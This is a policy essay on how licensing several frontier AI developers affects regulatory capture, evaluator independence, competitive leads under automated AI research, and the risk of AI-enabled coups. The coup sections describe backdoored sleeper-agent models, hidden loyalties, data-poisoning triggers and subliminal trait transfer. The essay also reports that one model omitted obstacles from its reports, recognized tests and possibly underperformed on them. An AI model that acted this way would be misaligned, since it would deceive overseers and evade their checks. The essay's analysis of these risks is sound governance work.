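The American Conservative also says that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's funding statement names more than a dozen supporters and omits Open Philanthropy, but the list is incomplete, so it doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Open Philanthropy did fund METR's parent organization before METR became independent in 2023. METR's profile *Holden Karnofsky* describes him as a former unpaid adviser and discloses that he has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

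METR says it has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to such gifts, with limits that included excluding senior decision-makers and keeping the total below half its funding.

Some of METR's donors have closer financial ties to Anthropic than the magazine describes. METR's statement lists Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Eric Schmidt and Tallinn invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If they still hold shares, they gain when evaluators find Anthropic's models safe. There is no sign that either has influenced a report, but a rule against taking money from AI companies doesn't cover donations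 from charities funded by those companies' investors.

Developers probably influence METR more through the access they grant than through donations. Early in 2026 METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human permission. The companies couldn't veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But any of them could have left the project without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good working relationships affected its decisions. It objected to relatively few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. If a regulator's evaluators also avoided such comparisons, the regulator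 would lose one of the main benefits of having several licensees.

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach had similar problems. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but their choices also reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

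Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish their main findings without editorial control. According to people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control as of 5 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. A new evaluator would therefore have reason to please Anthropic until it had earned the company's trust. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

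OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approves of the assessors chosen but finds that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Earlier that autumn, OpenAI had fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they were fired because of their contact with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators.

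### Whether several licensees make capture harder

Rival licensees disagree about rules that would help one of them more than another. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, disagree on whether anyone should be able to block a release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposes most state AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger ones. An official who hears both sides can learn from each what the other would prefer to leave out.

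Having several licensees also makes officials less dependent on any one firm for technical knowledge. If Boeing said a test was unnecessary, the FAA had no other American maker of large airliners to ask. An AI regulator could ask the other licensees.

Rivalry among the licensed companies protects less against capture where their interests coincide. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought control over evaluators' publications and asked for an antitrust exemption, and both would gain from rules that made entry expensive. The airlines argued before the board over individual routes for forty years, but that did not get a new competitor into their group. Companies without licenses have the strongest reason to complain about barriers to entry. They include developers of open models, chipmakers such as Nvidia and start-ups that build on open weights, and some have plenty of money for lobbying. A law designed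 to resist capture would give these companies a formal right to comment and to sue.

### Who should assign and pay the auditors

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from Gujarat, India, where the most polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

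An AI regulator could do the same with a levy on licensees, which would be close to the pooled funding Anthropic says it wants. But the danger of a model is harder to measure than smoke, so rechecking would work best for tests that a second team can repeat, such as a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. There are also few competent evaluators. With only five or six, each would soon return to a developer it had audited before and might still hope for a job there.

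Credit rating agencies show how hard it is to change who pays once a system is in place. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate some new securities. The final law ordered a study first, and issuers still choose their own agencies.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests counting test hours according to who did the testing. Each evaluator's hours h are multiplied by a weight ι for independence and a weight α for access, and the regulator adds up the results:

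tested hours = Σ h × ι × α

His illustrative access weights run from 1.0 for a model's full weights and internals down to 0.2 for ordinary use through an interface. Suppose a developer gives full access to an evaluator it pays, with an independence weight of 0.3, and ordinary access to a fully independent one. After 1,000 hours each, the paid evaluator has contributed 300 tested hours and the independent one 200. The developer gets more credit for testing by the evaluator it pays, so the regulator would have to require equal access for both.

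### Watching the officials

Independent auditors achieve little if officials ignore them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy called tripartism, in which the law gives a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in its negotiations with the company, and the same right to take the company to court. The group can then act if officials overlook a violation. Companies might try to win over the group, so Ayres and Braithwaite would let other groups compete for its place.

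In AI, the group's members would need security clearance to see weapons tests, and funding from outside the industry. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the evaluators' association is closely tied to the industry through shared donors and staff. For example, the head of one member organization used to advise OpenAI on policy. Giving a seat to a consumer group or a union would bring in people from outside these circles, but they would need technical staff to make use of the seat.

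**Cooling-off periods** limit what officials can do for a company after they leave government. Federal law already bars many senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year. Research on how the prospect of a private-sector job affects officials is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. A study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that those who left for private law firms had generally been tougher in court, perhaps to show their skill. An AI licensing official's job would be closer to a patent examiner's than to a trial lawyer's, because it also involves ruling on applications.

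A long ban would also make hiring harder, because the regulator has to compete with salaries at the companies it oversees. The regulator could instead ban evaluators from discussing jobs with a company while they are assessing it. The evaluators' association has its own standard, but Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers.

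### Private watchdogs

Hassabis's proposed industry body would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which has more than 3,000 member firms. Nearly every broker that deals with the public has to belong. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. If four AI developers funded a similar body equally, each would supply a quarter of its budget, so a threat to leave would be serious unless the law required membership.

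The nuclear power industry created its own watchdog after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and keeps its reports confidential. Operators cooperate partly because another serious accident could shut them all down, and a government regulator enforces minimum rules. AI developers also share a risk of public backlash, but they compete for the same customers, so they would be warier of revealing their weaknesses to one another.

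Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes several private certifiers that the government authorizes and oversees. A developer that chose to join one and met its standard would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and he wants certifiers to compete on cost, methods and standards. Companies that don't join would stay under ordinary liability law, so no developer would need a license.

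Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among certifiers, the problem Becker and Milbourn found in credit ratings. Competition is risky when a company chooses its own inspector and benefits from a lenient one. Jack Clark of Anthropic and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield similarly propose that the government license private regulators, set the results they must achieve and audit them. The government could combine these ideas by authorizing several certifiers and assigning one to each developer at random. It could still compare certifiers by how often their clients had serious incidents, but developers couldn't shop for a lenient one.

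### A record that would reveal capture

The Civil Aeronautics Board approved none of 79 applications, and that record was damning because anyone could check it. An AI regulator could likewise publish each application's dates, the evaluators' advice, the decision, the reasons for it, and any later incident involving the model. It could keep secret any details that might help an attacker, but officials would still have to say whether they followed the advice.

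Even a short record can help show whether a regulator favors established companies. Suppose that over five years evaluators advise against ten releases, six by established licensees and four by newcomers. Officials overrule the advice on all six of the established licensees' releases and none of the newcomers'. If a company's standing made no difference, the chance that all six exceptions would go to established licensees would be 1 in 210. Officials might have good reasons, such as better safeguards at the older companies. An independent panel could check by reviewing the same files with the companies' names removed, although experts would probably recognize some of the models.

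To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, the record would also have to show what the companies asked for. Officials could log every meeting with a licensee and publish each draft rule beside the changes the companies requested. The record should include the later jobs of officials and evaluators too, since a single move is weak evidence of capture but a pattern of lenient decisions before such moves would be strong evidence.

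An agency can favor the firms it licenses by dropping a planned inspection or letting a proposed rule lapse, and neither produces a decision that anyone can appeal. The law could require officials to record each dropped inspection and lapsed proposal, with the reason, and let an outside auditor check the record against the agency's internal plans.

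## Whether the licensed firms stay level as AI speeds up AI research

Even with an honest regulator, licensing several firms would lose most of its benefit if one pulled far ahead. Customers would have no good substitute, and rivals could no longer check the leader's work. To find hidden biases in a model, for example, a rival needs AI of about the same strength.

A government could still restrain such a company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note labelled work in progress, argues that a private company is less likely to escape control than a government-led project, because its government has far more physical power and can monitor the company or take it over. But then the government would be the only check left on the company. According to the note, a leader's power over everyone else depends on how fast AI progress is, how long it lasts and how little it relies on outsiders.

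### Who has led, and by how much

The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model led for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led longest of the models after GPT-4, at just over three months.

These figures are counted by model, so they include cases where a company overtook its own model. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini came first, in September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 replaced it in December. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record at the end of March 2025, after OpenAI had led for six and a half months. OpenAI took it back 16 days later with o3, which was followed by o3-pro. Only two of these four changes moved the lead to another company.

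The table gives the best score of each of the three leading companies in the autumn of 2026.

| Index and date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, 1 September | 162.5 | 161.7 | About 157 |
| Epoch, 23 October | 169 | 169 | 166 |
| Epoch, 11 November | 174 | 169 | At most 169 |
| Artificial Analysis, after 17 November | 65 | 62 | 60 |

The October scores come from Mantell and Stewart (2026) and the November scores from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), both in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI recalculates its scores as new test results arrive, so scores from the same month are easier to compare than scores from different months. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had 166 points soon after its release and 169 in October.

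In November, Anthropic led by 5 points on Epoch's index, about four months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year. The lead lasted eight days, until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi writes that the index then had the two companies' models "neck and neck." Any company can look far ahead in the week after a release, so a regulator should compare companies over a full round of releases.

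How level the firms look also depends on the test. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 3 points in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its highest effort setting. One step lower, the top models tie at 62, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields but rate it poorly at software engineering. A lead in software engineering matters more here than one in law or finance, because engineers can use a model that is good at it to build the next model.

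### How automated research could widen a lead

Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every D months, and one company is L months ahead of another. The leader's score is then

2^(L/D)

times the follower's. With a three-month lead and a doubling time of four months, that is 2^0.75, or about 1.7. If the measure doubles every month, it is 2³, or 8.

Four months is close to the recent doubling time of METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, one doubling roughly matched 5 points on the index when it launched. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains 5 points in a little over four months, if that relationship still holds.

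The ratio can jump from 1.7 to 8 while the lead in months stays the same. Suppose that once AI reaches a certain level, it speeds up research enough to cut the doubling time from four months to one. By the time the follower reaches that level, three months after the leader, the leader has doubled its score three more times and is 8 times ahead. The follower then speeds up too, so the ratio stays at 8. An official who measured the lead only in months would see three months throughout, although the gap would now equal a year of progress at the old pace.

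The lead, measured in months, could also grow if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Whether AI progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each feedback loop.

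In a simplified model with one feedback loop, a loop too weak to sustain itself can still turn a 10% advantage into a 50% one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% better AI makes researchers 5% more productive, an elasticity of 0.5. Suppose also that 5% more research makes the AI 3% better, an elasticity of 0.6. The product of the two elasticities is 0.3, so a 10% improvement brings a further 3%, then 0.9% and so on, for a total of about 14%. With a product of 0.8, the total would be 50%. With a product of 1 or more, each round would be at least as large as the one before, and progress would sustain itself.

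*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two factors that slow self-improvement. Improvements get harder to find as the frontier advances, and a better model takes time to make research more productive. Both help a follower, which can copy methods the leader had to discover and can catch up while the leader waits for its new model to speed up its research. The leader also needs chips to test its ideas, however many its AI produces.

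### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Also in September, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

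AI can do a large share of the work without an equally large gain in speed. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and the rest went on as before, Anthropic would finish the same research in 74% of the time. A doubling time of four months would fall to three, and a three-month lead would mean a ratio of 2 instead of 1.7. To reach a doubling time of one month, AI would have to do 75% of the work instantly. The calculation leaves out research that nobody would have done without AI, which could make the gain larger, and delays in getting chips, which would make it smaller.

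OpenAI's tests suggest that its models' research skills are improving quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The tests include diagnosing failed experiments at OpenAI, writing faster code for its chips and cutting the time it takes to train a small language model. thezvi calls the gain on the training test "a huge jump," but thinks the tests give a good picture only when combined with experience of using the model inside the company. OpenAI also found that the model was more likely than its predecessor to omit obstacles it had met from its reports. This is a serious fault in a research assistant, because a scientist who doesn't hear about a failed step may build on it.

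In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with one attempt each and no human help. The best closed models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with the newest models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Developers can get more from a model by letting it try many times and keeping what works, so these results probably understate what AI contributes inside a laboratory.

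Claude Fable 5.2 might be an early sign of acceleration. It raised the record on Epoch's index by 5 points about 67 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, nearly twice the usual rate. Bogaart and colleagues confirm that the score is above the earlier trend but call it "just one data point." thezvi suggests that Anthropic, which had been behind OpenAI on this index, may instead have caught up as its resources grew.

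Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also allow that AI could improve on AI research benchmarks without improving at other valuable work. The gaps between companies are consistent with their estimate, since Google could hardly have gained 9 points in about six weeks, from 157 in early September to 166 in mid-October, if feedback were already widening a leader's advantage. But this evidence covers only released models, and a company could be further ahead with an unreleased one.

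### License terms that would keep companies level

A license could limit how far ahead the leading company may get. The limit would have to be a ratio of capabilities, since a fixed limit in months would allow a growing advantage as progress sped up. Officials who wanted no company to be more than twice as capable as the next would set the maximum lead at the time capabilities currently take to double.

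| Doubling time | Ratio after a three-month lead | Largest lead if the ratio may not exceed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 | 4 months |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 2 months |
| 1 month | 8 | 1 month |

When a company passed the limit, the regulator could restrict the computing it used for training, a power the SAFE AI Act draft would give officials. The company would therefore want to look weaker than it was. A model's scores can mislead even when the company is honest. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor did, and thezvi suspects the model held back on some biology questions for that reason.

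Keeping companies close together also adds risk, because in the 2013 race model a leader takes fewer safety precautions when its lead is small. Without a minimum safety standard for every company, a cap on the leader would therefore make the race more dangerous.

A duty to share safety results would be easier to accept. Suppose the license forbids release without a safeguard that the leader has and a follower would need four months to develop. If the leader has to share it, the follower saves those four months. But sharing safeguards would not reduce a lead that comes from better research tools. To reduce that lead, the leader would have to sell the other licensees access to its best research model as soon as its own engineers began to use it.

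The leading companies are making it harder for others to train on their models' outputs. OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation with GPT-6.2. A license could let licensed companies train on one another's outputs while still excluding everyone else, though each company given access would be another place where thieves could steal them.

**Limits on internal use** slow the feedback loop directly by delaying when a new model can help build the next. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and Amodei has suggested 60 to 90. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If work on each model began when its predecessor came out, a 14-day wait would keep engineers from using the newest model for about a fifth of that period. With a 90-day wait, no model could help build its immediate successor.

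If every licensee had to wait equally long, all of them would slow down and the leader would keep the same head start in months. To narrow that lead, the regulator could make only the leader wait up to 90 days, or until another licensee had a comparable model. The regulator could also set conditions instead of a fixed wait. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before OpenAI let more of its staff use Astra in its coding tool, it evaluated the model's behavior, isolated its research environments better and built Control Room, a system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. A license could require such steps and an inspection to confirm them.

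### The objection about foreign rivals

If an American regulator holds back the leading American company, a Chinese developer may catch up. Opponents can cite Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, the index found that the gap had "effectively closed" and that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023 suggests a larger lead. The two figures are hard to compare because a gain of a few percent on a difficult test can take months.

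Supporters of a cap can reply that it holds the leader only to the level of its closest licensed rivals. If the leader is four months ahead of the second American company and seven months ahead of the best Chinese one, waiting for the second company still leaves the United States three months ahead of China. At a doubling time of four months, the wait cuts the American advantage from 3.4 times to 1.7 times. When the top American companies are as close together as they were in late November, the cap does not reduce that advantage.

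The objection is stronger if the second American company is behind a foreign one, because the cap would then let the foreign company take the lead. A law that lifted the cap whenever a foreign model came within, say, two months of the leader would free the leader to speed up when the race was closest. A cap on one country's companies therefore can't replace an agreement with the other country.

### Signs that one company is pulling away

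If one licensed firm led for a long time, that would not be enough evidence that the others couldn't catch up. GPT-4 led for about a year, and OpenAI's rivals still caught up. But AI did very little AI research in 2023, so having the best model didn't speed up OpenAI's research much. A year-long lead would be more alarming now.

The regulator could count how often a new record comes from a different company than the last one. This happened in two of the four changes taken from Epoch AI's table. If the rate stays at one half and the record changes every seven weeks, the chance that one company keeps it through six changes in a row, or about ten months, is 1 in 64. Four changes are a small sample, so officials should recalculate the rate from the full list of records.

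They could also measure how long the second and third companies take to match each new record, and divide that delay by the current doubling time. OpenAI took eight days to match Claude Fable 5.2. If that delay grew to three months, then four, then five over successive releases while the doubling time shrank, the group would be turning into one leader and some followers. The third company's delay matters as much as the second's, because a group of two is more likely to collude and leaves officials with only one replacement.

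Release dates can hide a gap between the licensed firms. The public never saw the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, but OpenAI's engineers could have been using it. Each licensee would have to tell the regulator when its staff first used every new model, how the model scored on research tasks that day and how much of the company's research it was doing. If the leader's internal scores rose faster than its rivals' for several models in a row, officials could act before the gap appeared on any public index.

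## Whether several licensed developers make an AI-enabled coup harder

A company far ahead of its rivals, or a president who controlled such a company, might be able to use AI to take over the country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power this way, including in an established democracy.

Seizing power has always taken many people to occupy the parliament, arrest opponents and run the television stations, and any of them could refuse. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within days.

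Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or warning someone. The chance that all of them cooperate and keep quiet is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is 77%. People influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a plot that needs fewer people has fewer chances to fail.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove the need for cooperation. A military or political leader could replace staff with AI that obeys only that leader. The head of an AI project could build hidden loyalties into systems that others use, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government. Or a few executives or officials could use exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design to gain power until they could take over.

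### What four companies change

Licensing four developers does little to keep military AI from obeying one leader. Armies expect subordinates to follow orders, so a developer could build an obedient system without anyone corrupting the company, and all four might sell one. If the armed forces divided their systems among the four developers, a general who wanted every drone to obey him would have to alter four companies' software. But a government could drop any developer whose AI refused too many orders.

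Rivals help more against hidden loyalties, but their help is limited. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. A year later, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model through an interface, failed. A competitor that buys access to a rival's model has the same kind of access as the fourth team.

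Having several suppliers also limits the damage if an AI's hidden loyalty goes undetected. If one company's AI runs the power grid, another's runs army logistics and a third's guards government networks, a plotter at one company controls only part of what a coup needs.

If the companies are about equally capable, no single company has sole access to the most powerful AI. If one company's AI breaks into government networks, officials can ask the others to help find the intruder. This works only if no company has a growing lead and officials notice the attack in time. It also fails where attacking is easier than defending, because a company that could design the same weapon can't necessarily stop it.

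Licensing more companies does not add insiders who could expose a plot at one of them, because staff at the others would not know about it. Suppose five people at one licensee know about a hidden loyalty and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 41%. With 20 such insiders in a single project, it would be 88%. But if employees of a single project were more afraid to speak because they had nowhere else to work, and each had only a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance would fall to 33%.

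### The arithmetic of subversion

Here, a company counts as subverted if plotters control its AI well enough to use it in a coup. If each of four companies has an independent 10% chance of being subverted, there is a 34% chance that at least one is, as in the earlier theft example, and a 0.01% chance (0.1⁴) that all four are.

The risks may not be independent, because a single event could subvert all the companies at once. Let c be the chance of such a common cause, and let P be the chance of a given outcome without it. The chance of that outcome is then

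c + (1 − c)P

The table uses a 5% chance of a common cause. The last row gives the risk for a single project with the same 10% chance of subversion.

| What the plotters need | Independent risks only | With a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of four companies | 34% | 38% |
| At least two | 5.2% | 10% |
| At least three | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| All four | 0.01% | 5.0% |
| The only project | 10% | 14.5% |

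If subverting one company is enough for a coup, four licensees are more than twice as dangerous as a single project. If plotters must subvert at least three, four licensees are much safer, but nearly all the remaining risk comes from a common cause that could subvert several companies at once, and adding companies would not reduce that risk.

Let q be the chance that one subverted company could succeed against three loyal ones, and assume that plotters otherwise need three companies. The risk with four licensees is then

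0.377q + 0.054(1 − q)

This equals the single project's 14.5% when q is about 28%. The benefit of several licensees therefore depends on whether subverting one company is enough for a coup and on how independent the companies are.

### What licensees have in common

Frontier developers are less independent than their number suggests, partly because they train on much of the same public text. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a hidden trigger. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models probably have. A trigger that made models loyal to an attacker would be harder to plant, but anyone who managed it might affect models at several companies at once.

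A hidden loyalty could also spread from one model to another. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI could pass on a loyalty when it helps build its successors. Another 2025 paper, *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated, such as lists of numbers. The effect appeared when both models started from the same or a closely matched model, which is less likely between companies. Auditors would still have to watch for loyalties spreading this way if licensees were allowed to train on one another's outputs.

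Licensing itself creates a common cause of subversion, because a government that can revoke every license can pressure every licensee. If, for example, this raises the chance of a common cause from 5% to 8%, the chance that all the companies are subverted also rises to about 8%, whether there are four companies or ten.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Developers have already faced such pressure without a licensing law. Most of the facts below are undisputed, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

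American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of it. Anthropic dropped most of its limits on military use but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible, and that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably.

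Would-be dictators have always needed many willing people to carry out surveillance and use armed force. Lin's order does not mention a plan for a coup, though, and the department asked only for lawful uses.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services, so every supplier faced the same demand. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the department had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop the department and its partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without its limits on use.

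Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Some agencies cut off access within hours. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. The same day Emil Michael, who was the department's negotiator and had written its risk assessment, emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

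### Whether rivals resisted

After the break with Anthropic, OpenAI made a new deal to supply the Defense Department, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over 'supply chain risk' designation*. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater." MeriTalk (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic. It planned to finish by 30 September, seven months after Trump's order, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*.

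Some OpenAI and Google employees, signing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Trade groups whose members include Google also filed a brief. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for the case lists no brief that a rival frontier developer filed in its own name.

A government with several suppliers can get around a refusal more easily. Suppose each company has a 70% chance of refusing a dangerous request, independently of the others. A sole supplier would comply 30% of the time, while at least one of four suppliers would comply 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). OpenAI's decision fits this pattern, but it is one case, and OpenAI may have thought its own safeguards were adequate.

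Anthropic could afford to refuse because it could still sell to companies that did no military work. Even so, it estimated that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and more than a hundred business customers asked how the measures would affect them.

Anthropic also had a model that the government wanted. In April 2026 it briefed officials on Claude Mythos Preview and gave government partners access for cyber defense. White House officials discussed working with the company while the Defense Department defended the designation in court. If all four licensees had equally good models, the government could credibly threaten to revoke a dangerous company's license, but also the license of one it merely found inconvenient.

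### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 26 March, Lin blocked the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled for the company. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott the company. The department's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, which Michael wrote after Hegseth had announced the designation.

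On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes this partly to differences in the laws' wording. The statute in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary," while the other covers "any person." The appeals court therefore held that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. It also treated the department's failure to hear Anthropic first as harmless error.

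The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin saw the designation as punishment for public criticism. In an April order (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude*, 2026), the appeals judges had already called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the designation. In September the majority found that the designation had nothing to do with Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether the department's worry was reasonable. The majority accepted that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

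Michael could therefore declare, after a California court ruled for Anthropic, that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk," as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reports. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government "only had to win once." If each of the two statutes independently gave it an even chance, it had a 75% chance of winning at least once. A licensing law that offered a third such route would raise that to 88%. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

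### What a license would add to the pressure

Both courts accept that the Defense Department could always choose another supplier. But in Lin's view, it could not lawfully turn every military contractor against Anthropic. A licensing regulator could do more damage with one decision, because a company without a license could not train or release new models for anyone. In June 2026, a single Commerce Department letter about foreign users had already led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer.

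Court delays would add to the harm. Lin's first order came 27 days after the announcements of 27 February. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation, saying Anthropic faced only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm." It decided the case 206 days after the designation. At the usual rate of progress, a company that could not train new models for that long would fall about 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index. Most companies would probably give in before a court ruled.

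### License conditions against a coup

A license could also carry conditions that make a coup harder. Different conditions protect against different plotters, and some do little if the government is plotting the coup.

| Condition | Helps most against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same ban on illegal use in every model | A government looking for a more willing supplier | Leaves out dangerous uses that are legal |
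| Audits for hidden loyalties | Plotters inside a company | The auditors may miss one or be corrupt |
| Separate access for Congress and the courts | A president with exclusive access | Gives thieves more places to attack |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Plots that still need staff | Very few people may know |
| Revocation only through a court | Political pressure on licensees | Can slow the response to a real danger |

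A shared ban on illegal use would stop a government from replacing a company that refused to help break the law with one that agreed. The ban would have to come from a statute, since an agreement among competitors not to supply a customer could be an illegal boycott. But it would not have settled the Pentagon dispute, because the department said it wanted only lawful uses. Congress would have to decide whether to forbid uses such as mass surveillance with AI, instead of leaving the question to a contract.

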